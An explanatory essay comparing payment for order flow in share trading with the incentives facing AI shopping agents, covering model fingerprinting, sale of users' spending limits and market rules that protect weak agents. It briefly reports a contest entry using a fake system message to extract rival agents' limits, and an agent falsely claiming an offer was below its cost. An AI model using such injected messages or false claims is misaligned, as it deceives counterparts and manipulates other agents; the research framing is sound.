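A provider that owes its users good terms may also take money from the merchants on the other side. Many stockbrokers already charge customers little or nothing to trade and collect money from the trading firms that fill the orders, a practice called *payment for order flow*. Britain and the EU have banned it, while the United States mostly relies on disclosure. Merchants have similar reasons to pay for access to an AI agent's users, and stronger reasons to find out which agent they are dealing with.

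### Who pays for a free trade

Suppose the best public prices for a share are $49.98 for sellers and $50.02 for buyers. A customer orders 100 shares through an app that charges no commission.

1. The broker sends the order to a wholesaler instead of an exchange.
2. The wholesaler sells the customer the shares at $50.01. That is a cent better than the public price, so the customer gets $1 of price improvement.
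3. The wholesaler pays the broker 0.2 cents a share, or 20 cents.
4. If the shares are really worth $50.00 each, the wholesaler has made $1 on the sale and has 80 cents left after paying the broker.

Suppose a rival wholesaler would have sold the shares at $50.005 and paid the broker nothing. The customer would have saved another 50 cents, and the broker would have lost its 20 cents. The broker's choice therefore costs the customer more than it earns the broker. The customer is unlikely to notice, because the app can truthfully show a $1 saving and no commission.

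The wholesaler can afford both the discount and the payment because small investors rarely know something it doesn't. According to the SEC's *Proposed Rule to Enhance Order Competition*, brokers sent wholesalers more than 90 percent of individual investors' orders for immediate trading. Prices move less against the firms that fill these orders than against those that fill orders on exchanges.

### What sorting does to everyone else

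Buyers of order flow choose whose orders they want. Battalio and Holden (2001) cite a 1991 industry committee that confirmed that excluding professional traders was standard practice. The dealers who receive the professionals' orders instead need wider spreads.

In Glosten and Milgrom's laptop market, the dealer asks $330 when 30 of every 100 customers know whether the laptops are faulty. Suppose a second dealer pays to receive 25 of the 70 uninformed customers. Informed customers now make up 30 of the first dealer's remaining 75, or 40 percent, so the first dealer has to ask $340. The second dealer can charge $335 and advertise a $5 saving on the public price, although the same customers paid $330 before the sorting began. The uninformed customers who remain with the first dealer pay $10 more than before.

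Price improvement can therefore overstate what customers gain, because the sorting may have worsened the public price used as the benchmark. Easley, Kiefer and O'Hara (1996), in *Cream-Skimming or Profit-Sharing?*, looked for such sorting in shares that traded in both New York and Cincinnati and were known to be part of order-purchase agreements. Orders in the two places carried significantly different amounts of information, a difference consistent with dealers buying the safe orders and leaving the risky ones to New York.

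That doesn't prove New York's prices got worse. In a 1997 study, Robert Battalio found that spreads in New York did not widen when Bernard Madoff's firm, then a large buyer of order flow, began buying orders in New York-listed shares. Perhaps the sorting was too mild to matter, or the extra competition made up for it.

The evidence is also mixed on how the practice affects the customers whose orders the wholesalers buy. Supporters argue that wholesalers compete for these orders and often beat exchange prices, a case made in City AM's *Banning payment for order flow is an EU blunder* (2026). The SEC agreed that customers got price improvement but estimated that they should have got another 1.08 basis points, which is about 11 cents on a $1,000 trade, or $1.5 billion a year in total. Both views can be right, since supporters compare customers' prices with the public quote, while the SEC compares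 them with what full competition might have produced.

The payments may not be the main problem, however, since they did not explain the price differences between brokers that Schwarz and colleagues measured. In the Robinhood case, though, the SEC blamed the app's poor prices largely on the unusually high payments it took from trading firms. A ban would remove an incentive that has sometimes cost customers a lot, but it would not guarantee good prices.

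### A ban, a stricter ban and an abandoned auction

Britain's regulator effectively banned brokers from selling customers' orders in 2012. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, reported in 2016 that the share of retail-sized trades in London made at the best quoted price rose from 65 percent in 2010 to more than 90 percent in 2014. This is encouraging, but other things also changed in those years, and a trade at the best quote is still worse than one that beats it. City AM reports that the regulator is now reviewing its position.

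The EU's ban took effect in March 2024, but Germany, where the practice mattered most, used an exemption that lasted until 30 June 2026. Three weeks later the German regulator, BaFin, published guidance on what brokers could do instead. A&O Shearman's *PFOF is gone, the conflict of interest isn’t* (2026) describes three workarounds that BaFin rejected:

- The trading firm pays the customer, and the money then passes to the broker, which gives the customer a discount on its fee.
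- A second broker stands between the customer's broker and the trading firm and collects the payment.
- The broker's corporate group owns a trading venue, which charges inflated fees and returns the money as profit.

Brokers are not allowed to accept a payment even if they pass all of it to the customer. But they are allowed to trade against their own customers, because they then earn money by taking risk rather than from a third party's payment. As A&O Shearman point out, this moves the conflict of interest from choosing a trading firm to setting the price. In *PFOF Ban* (2026), Simmons & Simmons expect the guidance to suit large brokers, which can trade on their own account, and to cause smaller ones substantial problems.

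Trade Republic, a large German broker, now compares prices across exchanges and charges a €1 settlement fee, according to Finance Magnates' *Trade Republic Rebuilds Trade Execution as EU Payment-for-Order-Flow Ban Takes Hold*. A flat fee is easy to understand but takes a larger share of small orders, at 2 percent of a €50 purchase and 0.02 percent of a €5,000 one. The company has also obtained a licence for its own trading venue, which would let it act as a market maker, according to heise online's *Trade Republic receives license for its own trading venue*. The German ban is months old, so it is too early to tell whether customers get better prices.

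American regulators tried to make wholesalers compete without banning the payments. The SEC's 2022 proposal would have required wholesalers to auction most small investors' orders before filling them themselves. Each auction would have lasted 100 to 300 milliseconds, with no priority for the fastest bidder. A wholesaler could have skipped the auction by offering the midpoint of the public prices ($50.00 in the example above) or better.

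The SEC acknowledged that payment for order flow might decline sharply or disappear as a result, according to JD Supra's *SEC Proposes Rules To Enhance Order Competition*. The agency withdrew the plan in June 2025, and Proskauer's *SEC withdraws fourteen rule proposals* lists it among the abandoned rules, so nobody has tested whether auctions would recover the $1.5 billion. American brokers still have to publish quarterly reports on who pays them for orders and how much, but few customers could use these reports to work out what a particular trade cost.

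### A weak agent is attractive because it concedes

Small investors get a discount because their orders are profitable to fill and a wholesaler has to compete with the public quote to get them. A weak AI agent's business can be profitable too, but a private negotiation usually has no public quote to beat, so a merchant that recognises the agent can ask for a higher price.

*SocialGym* suggests how much recognition could be worth. In its bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81 percent of the offers that gave it less than half, while GPT-4o rejected 78 percent. Suppose a bicycle shop makes one final offer to each of these agents, with $40 of surplus at stake. An equal split is always accepted and earns the shop $20. A greedy offer gives the shop $28 and the buyer $12, and each model accepts it as often as it accepted such offers in the game.

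The greedy offer earns the shop an average of $22.68 against GPT-5-mini (0.81 × $28), compared with $20 from an equal split, but only $6.16 against GPT-4o. A shop that meets both models equally often and can't tell them apart would average $14.42 from greedy offers, so it offers everyone an equal split. Once it can tell them apart, it makes the greedy offer only to GPT-5-mini, whose user's average gain falls from $20 to $9.72. GPT-4o's user still gets $20. The shop gains only $2.68 per negotiation with GPT-5-mini, because about a fifth of its greedy offers fail.

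GPT-5-mini did unusually well overall in *SocialGym*'s economic games, so an agent that concedes is not necessarily weak. Accepting a poor offer makes sense when the alternative is nothing, but if the other side expects the agent to accept, it can offer less. Merchants would therefore have reason to sort agents by how readily they concede, whatever their general ability.

Sorting could still help a weak agent when hidden quality is the main worry. A dealer who buys used laptops can pay more to an agent that cannot spot a faulty batch, because that agent isn't picking out the bad ones to sell. If several dealers want its business and the agent compares their bids, its user may get a better price than an expert agent's user would. Small investors are in much the same position. If the agent takes the first bid, the dealers have no reason to share the benefit.

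### Can a merchant tell which model it faces?

An agent can probably tell which model it is negotiating with, at least when it already knows the likely candidates. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) trained a program on ordinary conversations, some about negotiation, with six models. After a few turns, the program identified the right model 98 percent of the time, and it could distinguish models of different sizes from the same family. However, the six models were mostly small or fairly old, and the method needs many labelled conversations with each model.

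Websites can also identify an agent by its behaviour, even if it never writes a message. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded how 14 models clicked, scrolled and paused while browsing, including on Amazon. On one of the two shopping tests, their program's score for identifying individual models ranged from about 45 to 92 percent, compared with roughly 7 percent for guessing. It was much worse at detecting that a visitor was a model it had not encountered before. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) similarly uses network traffic and browser behaviour to identify the agent visiting a site.

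None of these studies used an identification to change a price. In the bicycle example, the greedy offer beats the equal split only if the shop is at least 84 percent sure that it faces GPT-5-mini. White and colleagues' program would meet that threshold if it worked as well in real shops as in the study, but many of the identifications from clicks would not.

Bergemann and colleagues found that buyers who concede quickly reveal what they are willing to pay, so a merchant might not need the model's name. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) addresses the more general problem of predicting an unfamiliar agent's choices from a little of its behaviour.

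Merchants could also adapt their sales pitches to buying agents. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a seller's AI rewrote its product's description to suit a buying agent, based on the products that agent had been choosing.

Once a program has identified an agent, a merchant can use ordinary software to add 5 percent to the quote. Cosentino and colleagues found that AI agents often fail to profit from what they know about a counterpart, which is the best reason for doubt, but a merchant doesn't have to leave the price to a language model.

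### Payments from merchants to agent providers

A merchant's payments could reward a provider for keeping its agents weak. Suppose the bicycle shop would accept as little as $40, and buyers would pay up to $80. Strong agents settle at $55 and weak ones at $70, so the shop makes $15 from a user with a strong agent and $30 from a user with a weak one. It could pay the provider $10 for each customer with a weak agent and still have $20 left. If the provider then improved its model, its users would each save $15, and the provider would lose the $10 it received for each of them.

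Merchants already pay fees on some purchases made through AI assistants. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a small fee on each completed sale, and that the fee would not influence which products ChatGPT showed. It also said that when several merchants sold the same product, their ranking could depend on price, availability, quality and whether they had enabled the new checkout. A merchant that enabled the checkout, and so paid fees, could therefore have an advantage over one that did not, even if the size of the fee made no difference.

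The conflict may be worse when the marketplace itself supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues call these "bowling-shoe" agents, because customers borrow them on the premises, and warn that such agents may steer users towards the platform's interests. They also expect that advertising may pay for some agents, making them free to users.

Suppose shop A sells a laptop for $500 and pays the agent provider a 5 percent commission, while shop B sells the same laptop for $480 and pays 1 percent. The provider earns $25 from A and $4.80 from B, so it has a reason to send the user to the more expensive shop. Regulators could respond in several ways:

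- **Disclosure.** The provider tells the user that A pays it $25 and B pays it $4.80. This is far more useful than a general notice that it "may earn commission", but it only helps people who read it before the agent buys.
- **Equal fees.** Every shop pays the same $5 per sale. The provider no longer gains by choosing A over B, though it may still favour shops that pay over shops that don't.
- **Passing the money on.** The user receives the commission, so the laptop costs $475 from A and $475.20 from B. The commission has become a discount.
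- **A ban.** Users or advertisers have to pay for the agent instead.

Germany's rules forbid brokers to pass payments on, but this seems unnecessarily strict for shopping at posted prices. Anyone can compare $475 with $475.20. Equal fees or passed-on commissions would remove most of the conflict of interest and still let people use an agent without a subscription. A ban makes more sense for negotiated deals, because a user who can't see what a better agent would have paid can't tell whether a commission reduced the merchant's profit or raised the price.

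The German experience also suggests that banning only outside payments would favour large platforms. A marketplace that supplies the buyer's agent and sells its own goods receives no commission, yet it profits when the agent overpays. Unless the rule also covered steering buyers towards the provider's own products, smaller providers would lose their income while the largest kept the same conflict of interest.

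### Selling the user's limit

If a provider sells its user's $80 limit to the bicycle shop, the shop can ask for $79 and refuse to go lower. Payment for order flow at least gives customers some price improvement in return, but here the sale lets the shop charge the user more.

Some economists would object that better information can also lower prices. Xie cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra, who estimated that personalised prices would raise a company's profit by 19 percent compared with the best single price. More than 60 percent of customers would pay less, but customers' total surplus would fall by 23 percent, because those who paid more would lose more than the others gained. A sensible rule would let users reveal their limits, for example to get a student discount, and forbid providers to sell this information.

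Records of past negotiations need similar protection, even if they contain no names or stated budgets. Programs like Rani's must train on such records before they can estimate a new buyer's limit. A ban on selling histories would stop merchants and other companies from pooling records of millions of negotiations, though each merchant could still learn from its own. Users and the outside bodies that test agents should still have access to these records.

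Hiding one person's records also offers limited protection, since a seller can still learn about that person from other buyers with similar tastes. *Learning From Social Interactions* (2026) notes that earlier models of buyers who conceal their purchases left this out.

An agent can also reveal its user's spending limit without anyone selling that information. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 agents shop for headphones. Some agents were given a budget and told to keep it secret. Others received only a description of a customer, such as a graduate student with little money or a devoted audiophile. Another copy of Haiku then read the conversation and guessed the most the customer would pay.

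The guess rose by about $100 when the description suggested a customer who would pay $100 more, but by only about $21 when the secret budget was $100 higher. Deleting every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversation barely helped, because the agent still shopped like a student or an audiophile. It raised concerns about a $40 difference in price, or asked about lossless sound.

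The result may be weaker for real people. Alavi and Nozari decided what each imaginary customer would pay, and the same model played the buyer, the seller and the guesser, so the copies may have shared a stereotype. But a rule about selling data can't prevent this kind of leak, because nobody sells any data. Alavi and Nozari suggest turning the description into a generic request before the agent contacts a seller, varying the description between visits, or pooling many buyers' requests. All of these make the agent less able to shop for one particular person. Users who can state a budget might do that instead of describing themselves.

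### Hiding which model is bargaining

Concealing the model would protect accommodating agents in the bicycle example, since a shop that can't tell the models apart offers everyone an equal split. Users could still learn which model represents them, as long as merchants don't find out which model they face in each negotiation.

The technical defences are imperfect. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that random pauses between clicks made their program less accurate at identifying models, but retraining it on visits with such pauses restored most of its accuracy. Changing the software that connects the model to the browser reduced accuracy almost to chance, until they trained the program on both versions. Partial concealment may still be enough, because the greedy offer is no longer worth making if the bicycle shop is only 70 percent sure of the model.

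A harder problem is that some providers will want merchants to know which model their agents use. GPT-4o's user benefits if the shop learns that this agent rejects poor offers, so its provider has reason to offer proof. Merchants could then assume that agents without such proof accept poor offers. Letting providers hide their models would not protect users for long if the providers of tough agents all revealed theirs. The rule would have to require every provider to conceal its model, which would be difficult to enforce, or forbid merchants to set prices according to the model.

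An agent could conceal the user's identity as well. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Private Again*, imagine one that pays with a single-use card and has goods sent to a parcel locker, so the shop never learns whom it represents. A shop that knows nothing about a customer can't charge them more because of their race or postcode. But if some discrimination continues, the customer can't easily prove it, because the shop has no record of who its customers were. Mukherjee and Chang add that the people most exposed to discrimination are the least able to afford such an agent, and that shops might refuse to deal with agents.

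A regulator could gather some of the missing evidence by sending a merchant several hundred agents of its own, all with the same instructions and budget. Half would run on an accommodating model and half on a tough one, and the regulator would compare the merchant's opening quotes. Later prices would be less useful because they would differ anyway if one model haggled better. Before the merchant quoted a price, the agents would need to browse its site or ask a few questions so that it had some chance to recognise them. If the accommodating agents consistently received higher quotes, the regulator would have good evidence of sorting without identifying any real customers.

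## The case for trading rules that blunt the stronger side's advantage

Forcing every provider to hide its model from merchants would be difficult, but a marketplace could change how agents make offers so that either side gains less from recognising or outwitting the other. Economists who design markets often argue that the rules of trading matter more than the traders' ability. If they are right, a user with a cheap agent could still do reasonably well in a well-run market.

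### Random traders with a budget

The classic evidence comes from Gode and Sunder (1993), who replaced the people in a laboratory market with programs that made random offers. The market was a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. The programs had no strategy and learned nothing, but they had a budget limit. A buyer who valued the item at $80 would bid anything from $0 to $80, and a seller with a cost of $40 would ask anything from $40 up to some maximum. These programs realised close to 100 percent of the possible gains from trade, but Aldridge notes that random traders without the limit did not.

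The limit rules out loss-making trades, and the auction accounts for most of the remaining efficiency. Buyers with high values bid more on average, so they are more likely to trade than buyers with low values. A later replication, *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, found that the result depends on a subtle, previously unnoticed feature of Gode and Sunder's auction. That makes the figure of nearly 100 percent less general, but it is further evidence that small details of the rules can matter a great deal.

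Gode and Sunder's result concerns the total gains, but a weak agent's user cares about their own share. A clever seller who met the random buyer could ignore the low bids and wait for one near $80. The total gain would still be $40, and the seller would get nearly all of it. To protect the weaker side, a rule has to limit how a stronger trader can use its speed, patience or knowledge of the other side.

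### An auction every five seconds

Batch auctions aim to remove the advantage of speed. In the earlier example, news raised a share's value to $50.10 while a market maker was still offering to sell it at $50.01. In a batch auction, the market maker has until the end of the interval to cancel that offer. If it fails to, several rivals bid for the share in the same auction and push the price towards $50.10, so the market maker loses very little.

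Taiwan provided a test of this in reverse when its stock exchange, which had held an auction every five seconds, switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) compared 100 of the largest Taiwanese companies with similar companies in South Korea, which made no such switch. Their main comparison left out February, March and April because the pandemic was unsettling both markets.

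Losses from adverse selection rose by 36 percent relative to Korea. Market makers' other costs and profits fell by 11 percent, which offset part of the increase. Overall, the effective spread rose by 5.1 percent, or about 11 cents on a $1,000 trade. The increase came from the most heavily traded shares, while the two effects cancelled out in the less traded ones. Prices did not become clearly more accurate.

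Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports nearly the opposite, that spreads narrowed and the number of shares on offer more than doubled after the switch. Citadel Securities is a large market maker with an interest in the question, and Indriawan and colleagues' comparison with Korea is a good reason to prefer their result. But they studied only large companies, and Lee and colleagues found that trading in smaller ones became easier after the switch. Batch auctions may therefore help most where shares trade constantly and races are frequent.

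The main drawback of batch auctions is delay, since nobody can trade or see a new price between auctions. Longer intervals let prices go stale and shorter ones bring back some of the race to trade first, so the best length is somewhere in between. Many European batch auctions also depend on continuous markets for their prices. Aldridge cites a finding by the EU's markets regulator that 99.9 percent of orders in these auctions followed a price from elsewhere.

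Delay matters much less to someone buying a bicycle or hiring a builder. A marketplace could collect businesses' proposals for ten minutes, then show them all to the customer's agent at once. In Magentic Marketplace, where most agents took the first proposal they received, this would remove the reward for answering first. The marketplace should also shuffle the list, or some agents might choose the proposal at the top.

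### A delay of 350 microseconds

The American exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds, or millionths of a second, but its own computers receive price changes from other exchanges without the delay. They can therefore update customers' orders that are set to follow the wider market before a sniper's order arrives. A delay of 350 microseconds is more than enough for this, since the winners of London's races were typically ahead by 5 to 10. The delay does not help someone who posts a fixed price, because the message to cancel it is delayed too.

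There is some evidence that slowing the fastest traders helps everyone else. Research that Indriawan and colleagues cite found that American spreads narrow by 2.6 percent when rain disrupts some of the fastest trading strategies.

For AI agents, the equivalent would be a pause before an acceptance becomes binding. The ten sellers described earlier had told their agents to accept $150 for a games console that became worth $400 overnight. If they could withdraw until noon the next day, they would lose nothing. The pause would disadvantage buyers, because a seller could also use it to look for a higher bid. A marketplace could reduce that problem by allowing withdrawals only when public prices have moved by, say, 20 percent.

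### No trading past a better price

Rule 611 bars US markets from trading at a worse price than one quoted on another exchange. It covers only each exchange's best quote, and only if traders can accept that quote automatically. The rule was meant to protect buyers and sellers and to reward people for displaying good prices in public, since other markets could not bypass them.

The Order Protection Rule is still in force while the SEC considers its proposed repeal. According to the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), the rule has raised costs and encouraged too many exchanges, while more and more orders trade against undisplayed prices. The agency also argues that markets are now so well connected that brokers can find the best price without the rule. The deadline for public comments was 17 August, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes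 Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026).

Citadel Securities opposes the repeal. *华尔街巨头Citadel反对SEC废除股票最佳执行规则*, from the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026), reports the firm's estimate that repeal would save only about $250,000 a day in compliance costs. Citadel warns that traders will have less reason to display competitive prices if brokers can ignore them, and suggests protecting quotes only on exchanges with enough trading volume.

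A marketplace for agents could adopt a similar rule, under which no agent may pay $900 for a new phone while another shop on the site displays the same phone for $850. This would protect a weak agent even if it haggled badly. As with Rule 611, the marketplace should count only prices that a buyer can accept automatically, because otherwise shops could advertise bargains they never intend to honour. The rule would do little for used bicycles, because a bicycle with a lower price might be a worse bicycle.

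### Whoever arranges the queue

Batching does not protect anyone if the person running the batch can cheat. On many blockchains, which are shared public transaction records, pending orders are visible, and a "block builder" groups them into a batch and decides their sequence. Suppose a user orders a token priced at $100 and is willing to pay up to $103. The builder can buy tokens first, pushing up the price, let the user's order go through at nearly $103, and then sell its own tokens at the higher price. Aldridge describes such profits as an institutionalised form of the front-running that batch auctions were designed to remove.

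Designers have proposed several defences. Users can encrypt their orders until the builder has committed to a sequence, or the market can fill every order in a batch at the same price so that the sequence within it no longer matters. The market can also auction the right to trade just after a user's order and give the user some of the proceeds. Each defence has a drawback. Encryption adds a step and requires a reliable way to reveal the orders later, and someone still decides which orders get into a single-price batch.

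An agent marketplace could have the same conflict of interest. If it collects sealed offers for bicycles and also sells its own, it could read a buyer's bid of $65 and then ask for $65. To prevent this, each agent could first submit a scrambled version of its offer, which fixes the number without revealing it, and unscramble it after the deadline. An agent might refuse to reveal its offer if the trading is going badly for it, so the marketplace would probably need to take a deposit.

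### The bicycle by sealed offer

When the agents haggle freely over the bicycle, with limits of $40 and $80, the price depends on how well they negotiate. In an earlier example, a strong buyer's agent paid $55 and a weak one paid $70. Suppose instead that each side submits one sealed offer, under the split-the-difference rules that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied.

If both agents play their equilibrium strategies, each will *shade* its offer, bidding less or asking more than its true limit. The table compares this with the outcomes when one or both agents are honest.

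| | Buyer's bid | Seller's ask | Price | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both offer their true limits | $80 | $40 | $60 | 50% |
| Both shade | $61.67 | $51.67 | $56.67 | 42% |
| Only the seller shades | $80 | $51.67 | $65.83 | 65% |
| Only the seller shades, and knows the buyer is honest | $80 | $60 | $70 | 75% |

A buyer's agent that bids honestly pays about $9 more than one that bids below its user's true value, so skill still matters. But the format limits the loss because the seller has to choose its ask before it sees the bid. In a haggle, a seller that learned the buyer would pay $80 could have held out for $79.

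In the last row, a seller that expects an honest bid does best, on average, by asking $60. The buyer then pays $70, the same as the weak agent paid in free haggling. Sealed offers therefore work much better if the seller can't tell which model it faces.

Shading also rules out any deal with a surplus below $25, including some that two haggling agents might well have reached. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rules can remove this problem entirely.

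Larger markets can nearly avoid losing worthwhile trades. Aldridge describes a 1992 design by McAfee for many buyers and sellers of the same item. When necessary, it cancels the least valuable of the worthwhile trades and uses that pair's offers to set the prices for everyone else. No trader gains by misstating what the item is worth to them, and the market loses at most that one trade.

AI agents may bid below their true value even when doing so can't help them. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two models in a sealed auction where honest bidding is the best strategy. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while the other usually came close but bid its exact value in only one trial. The item still always went to the bidder who valued it most, so the mistakes didn't reduce the total gain. A marketplace could avoid these mistakes by asking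 users directly for the most they would pay and entering that amount as the bid.

### A fixed price in the middle

Someone outside the negotiation could also set a price that both agents can only accept or reject. Neither agent can then change the price, so neither gains by misstating its user's limit or by haggling. If the limits are again equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best fixed price is $50. Both sides accept it a quarter of the time, and those trades create an average surplus of $50, so the average gain per pair is $12.50.

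The sealed auction yields $14.06 if both agents play well. A fixed price yields about a ninth less but makes bargaining skill irrelevant, which could be worthwhile for users with weak agents.

The difficulty is choosing the price. A marketplace with many recent sales of the same laptop can use their average, but it may have few comparable sales for a vintage bicycle. When the seller posts the price, as in an ordinary shop, the buyer's agent can't be outhaggled, but the seller can still set the price high. If the shop can recognise agents and show each a different price, posted prices protect buyers much less.

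### What happens when everyone knows the limits

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trading is fairer when both sides have all the information, so that neither can exploit the other's ignorance. The study used ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In its double auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed offer that they could not revise. In one version, the agents learned only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they learned everyone's exact values and costs.

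Exact figures reduced the total gains for nine of the ten models. With Claude Opus 5.5 in every role, the market realised 94.6 percent of the possible gains when agents knew the rankings and 64.1 percent when they knew everything. The share fell from 97.4 to 62.1 percent with Grok 4.7, and from 98.9 to 91.0 percent with GPT-5.1.

The offers still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but too often the buyer offered less than the seller asked. In the bicycle example, a seller who knows that the buyer would pay $80 might ask $70, and a buyer who knows that the seller would take $40 might bid $50. They don't trade, even though any price between $40 and $80 would have suited both. An agent that doesn't know the other side's limit has more reason to make a cautious offer.

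People seem to cope better with complete information than the AI agents did. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* found that prices in human double auctions still converged on the competitive level when traders had complete information. This may be because traders in such markets can adjust as prices develop, while the AI agents had only one attempt.

The results for two-party bargaining were more mixed. Erdogan and colleagues had agents take turns proposing a price, and scored each negotiation 1 for an equal split, 0 for no deal and something in between for an unequal split, such as 0.75 for 75–25. With six messages, revealing both agents' limits, rather than only that a deal was possible, raised the average score for seven models and lowered it for three.

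More information sometimes led to more deals, but on worse terms for one side. Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80 to 100 percent, while the average score of its deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Its seller took 98.7 percent of the surplus when it made the first offer.

The number of messages allowed made a big difference. With only two, one agent makes an offer and the other must accept or reject it. When both sides knew the limits, Claude Opus 5.5's deals scored 0.24 on average with two messages and 0.92 with six. A marketplace that wants even splits should therefore be wary of one-shot offers when the limits are known, although Grok's results show that allowing more messages is not always enough.

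In most of these trials, copies of the same model bargained with each other. When Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models with one another, full disclosure reduced the auction's total gains by 5 to 15 percentage points in all six pairings. But they averaged the results over both roles, so these figures don't show which model's users lost more. The study is good evidence that a marketplace shouldn't publish everyone's limits, but it doesn't measure how well any rule protects the weaker side.

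### Telling a mediator instead

Users could tell a neutral mediator their limits without revealing them to the other side. In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue for mediation more generally, on the grounds that agents that each serve their own user can produce results that are bad for everyone.

Erdogan and colleagues tried a mediator in a different game where two agents swapped quantities of two goods. A third copy of the model proposed a swap that would maximise the total gains, and each agent privately accepted or rejected it. When the mediator had each side's exact valuations of the goods, the results came close to the maximum for all four models tested. When the agents had this information and negotiated directly, they did worse than when they had only each other's rankings. But a mediator with little information did worse than direct negotiation because it couldn't ask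 questions.

This mediator received the true values from the researchers. Real users would have a reason to misstate theirs, as they do in sealed bids. A bicycle buyer who expects the mediator to split the difference would do better to report a limit of $65 than $80, as long as a deal still happens. The mediator was also trying to maximise the total, which does not ensure a fair division. A marketplace that sells its own goods or earns more from high prices would be a poor choice to run such a mediator.

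### Numbers only, and a limit the agent can't override

A milder rule would let agents haggle, but only by exchanging numbers. It would block false claims about costs, as well as the fake system message that one contest entry used to extract its counterparts' limits. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of $22.40 said an offer of $25 was below its cost. The buyer, GPT-5.1, used this claim to estimate the seller's limit, and the talks ended without a deal, though one could have benefited both.

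Limiting unequal agents to sending numbers won't make them equal. The differences Liang and Xu found between companies' models persisted under that limit. A stubborn agent can still open with a high demand and wait.

The easiest rule to adopt is Gode and Sunder's budget limit, enforced by a software check outside the agent, as Liang and Xu recommend. Erdogan and colleagues used such a check, and it blocked 13 attempts by Claude Sonnet 5 to accept a loss-making price. In 11 of them, the model had recommended rejecting the offer in its written reasoning. For example, one buyer agent for which the item was worth $41.40 worked out that paying $55 would lose money and wrote "reject instead", but then tried to accept the offer.

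That buyer had already checked its arithmetic, so telling it to do so would not have helped. Albayaydh and Zhao similarly put a checking program between two bargaining agents and required them to make offers in a fixed format. Every negotiation ended in agreement, compared with about 97 and 93 percent for the two models when they negotiated freely, and the results varied less. With 30 trials for each condition, the difference in agreement rates could easily be due to chance. A hard limit would also still allow the $79 bicycle deal.

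### When there is more than a price to settle

The strongest argument against all these rules is that they suit only standard goods and deals over a single number. Suppose the bicycle's seller also has a child seat, worth $5 to the seller and $25 to the buyer, who has a toddler. A short conversation would uncover this and raise the surplus from $40 to $60. A sealed auction for the bicycle alone would miss it, and the lost $20 could easily be more than a weak agent would have lost by haggling.

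Erdogan and colleagues' trading game supports this objection. With two goods to swap, knowing the other side's ranking was often enough, and exact values sometimes just helped agents demand more. With ten goods, there were far more possible swaps, and exact values raised the total gains for nine of the ten models and left the tenth almost unchanged. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8 to 80.4 percent of the maximum.

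Conversation partly made up for missing information. When GPT-5.1's agents knew only their own values, allowing twelve messages instead of two raised the total gains by 30.6 percentage points. When they knew everything from the start, the extra messages added only 2.8 points. A ban on conversation would therefore do the most damage in complicated deals between people who know little about each other, such as many business contracts.

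One compromise is to let the agents talk freely about what to include, such as a child seat, a delivery date or a longer warranty, and then have them submit sealed offers for the price of the agreed package. This would keep much of the value of talking while limiting what a stronger agent could gain by haggling.

The separation can't be complete, because the first conversation affects the second. A buyer who asks eagerly about the child seat reveals something about their budget, as the headphone shoppers did in Alavi and Nozari's trials. A clever agent might also hide its interest in the seat until it got a concession in return. The marketplace could ask both agents to tell a mediator privately which extras they want, but then they would have to trust the mediator.

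A more serious gap is that these rules mainly address losses from poor bargaining and don't protect buyers from hidden faults. If the bicycle's frame is cracked, paying $61.67 is just as bad for the buyer whether the price was set by sealed bid or by haggling. A numbers-only rule would make matters worse by preventing the buyer's agent from asking about the frame. Where the weaker side loses by misjudging quality, as in the trading models, a marketplace would do better to require disclosure of known faults or give buyers a few days to return the goods.

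Marketplaces may also have little reason to choose the rules that are best for their users. Indriawan and colleagues found that trading volume rose when Taiwan gave up its auctions, even though trading became more expensive overall. Exchanges earn more when people trade more. A second-hand site that takes 5 percent of each sale has a similar incentive. It earns $3.50 if a weak agent pays $70 for the bicycle, $2.83 if sealed offers lower the price to $56.67, and nothing if shaded offers prevent the sale.

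## The case for relying on competition and wider access to strong agents

A marketplace that profits when its users overpay can still lose those users to a rival with better rules, and an agent provider can lose users to a competitor with better agents. Optimists expect this competition to protect most people without much new regulation. Shahidi and colleagues supply much of the reasoning for this view, though they consider the overall effect on people's welfare an open question.

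Shahidi and colleagues argue that because haggling takes time, most people approach a few sellers and settle quickly. An agent uses only computing power, so it can negotiate with many sellers at once and keep going for months, for example by starting in January 2026 on a rental for the summer of 2027. They also expect agents to help where one side trades far more often than the other. A family may buy a house once a decade from people who sell houses every day, and an agent that draws on millions of past transactions could make up for the family's inexperience.

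### Seven bicycles instead of one

With only one bicycle seller, a weak buyer's agent paid $70 and a strong one paid $55. Suppose a second seller has an equally good bicycle and would accept as little as $50. The weak agent tells each seller the other's quote and buys from the cheaper one. The first seller, who would accept as little as $40, can no longer hold out for $70, because the second would undercut any price above $50. The weak agent pays about $50, less than the strong agent paid with a single seller.

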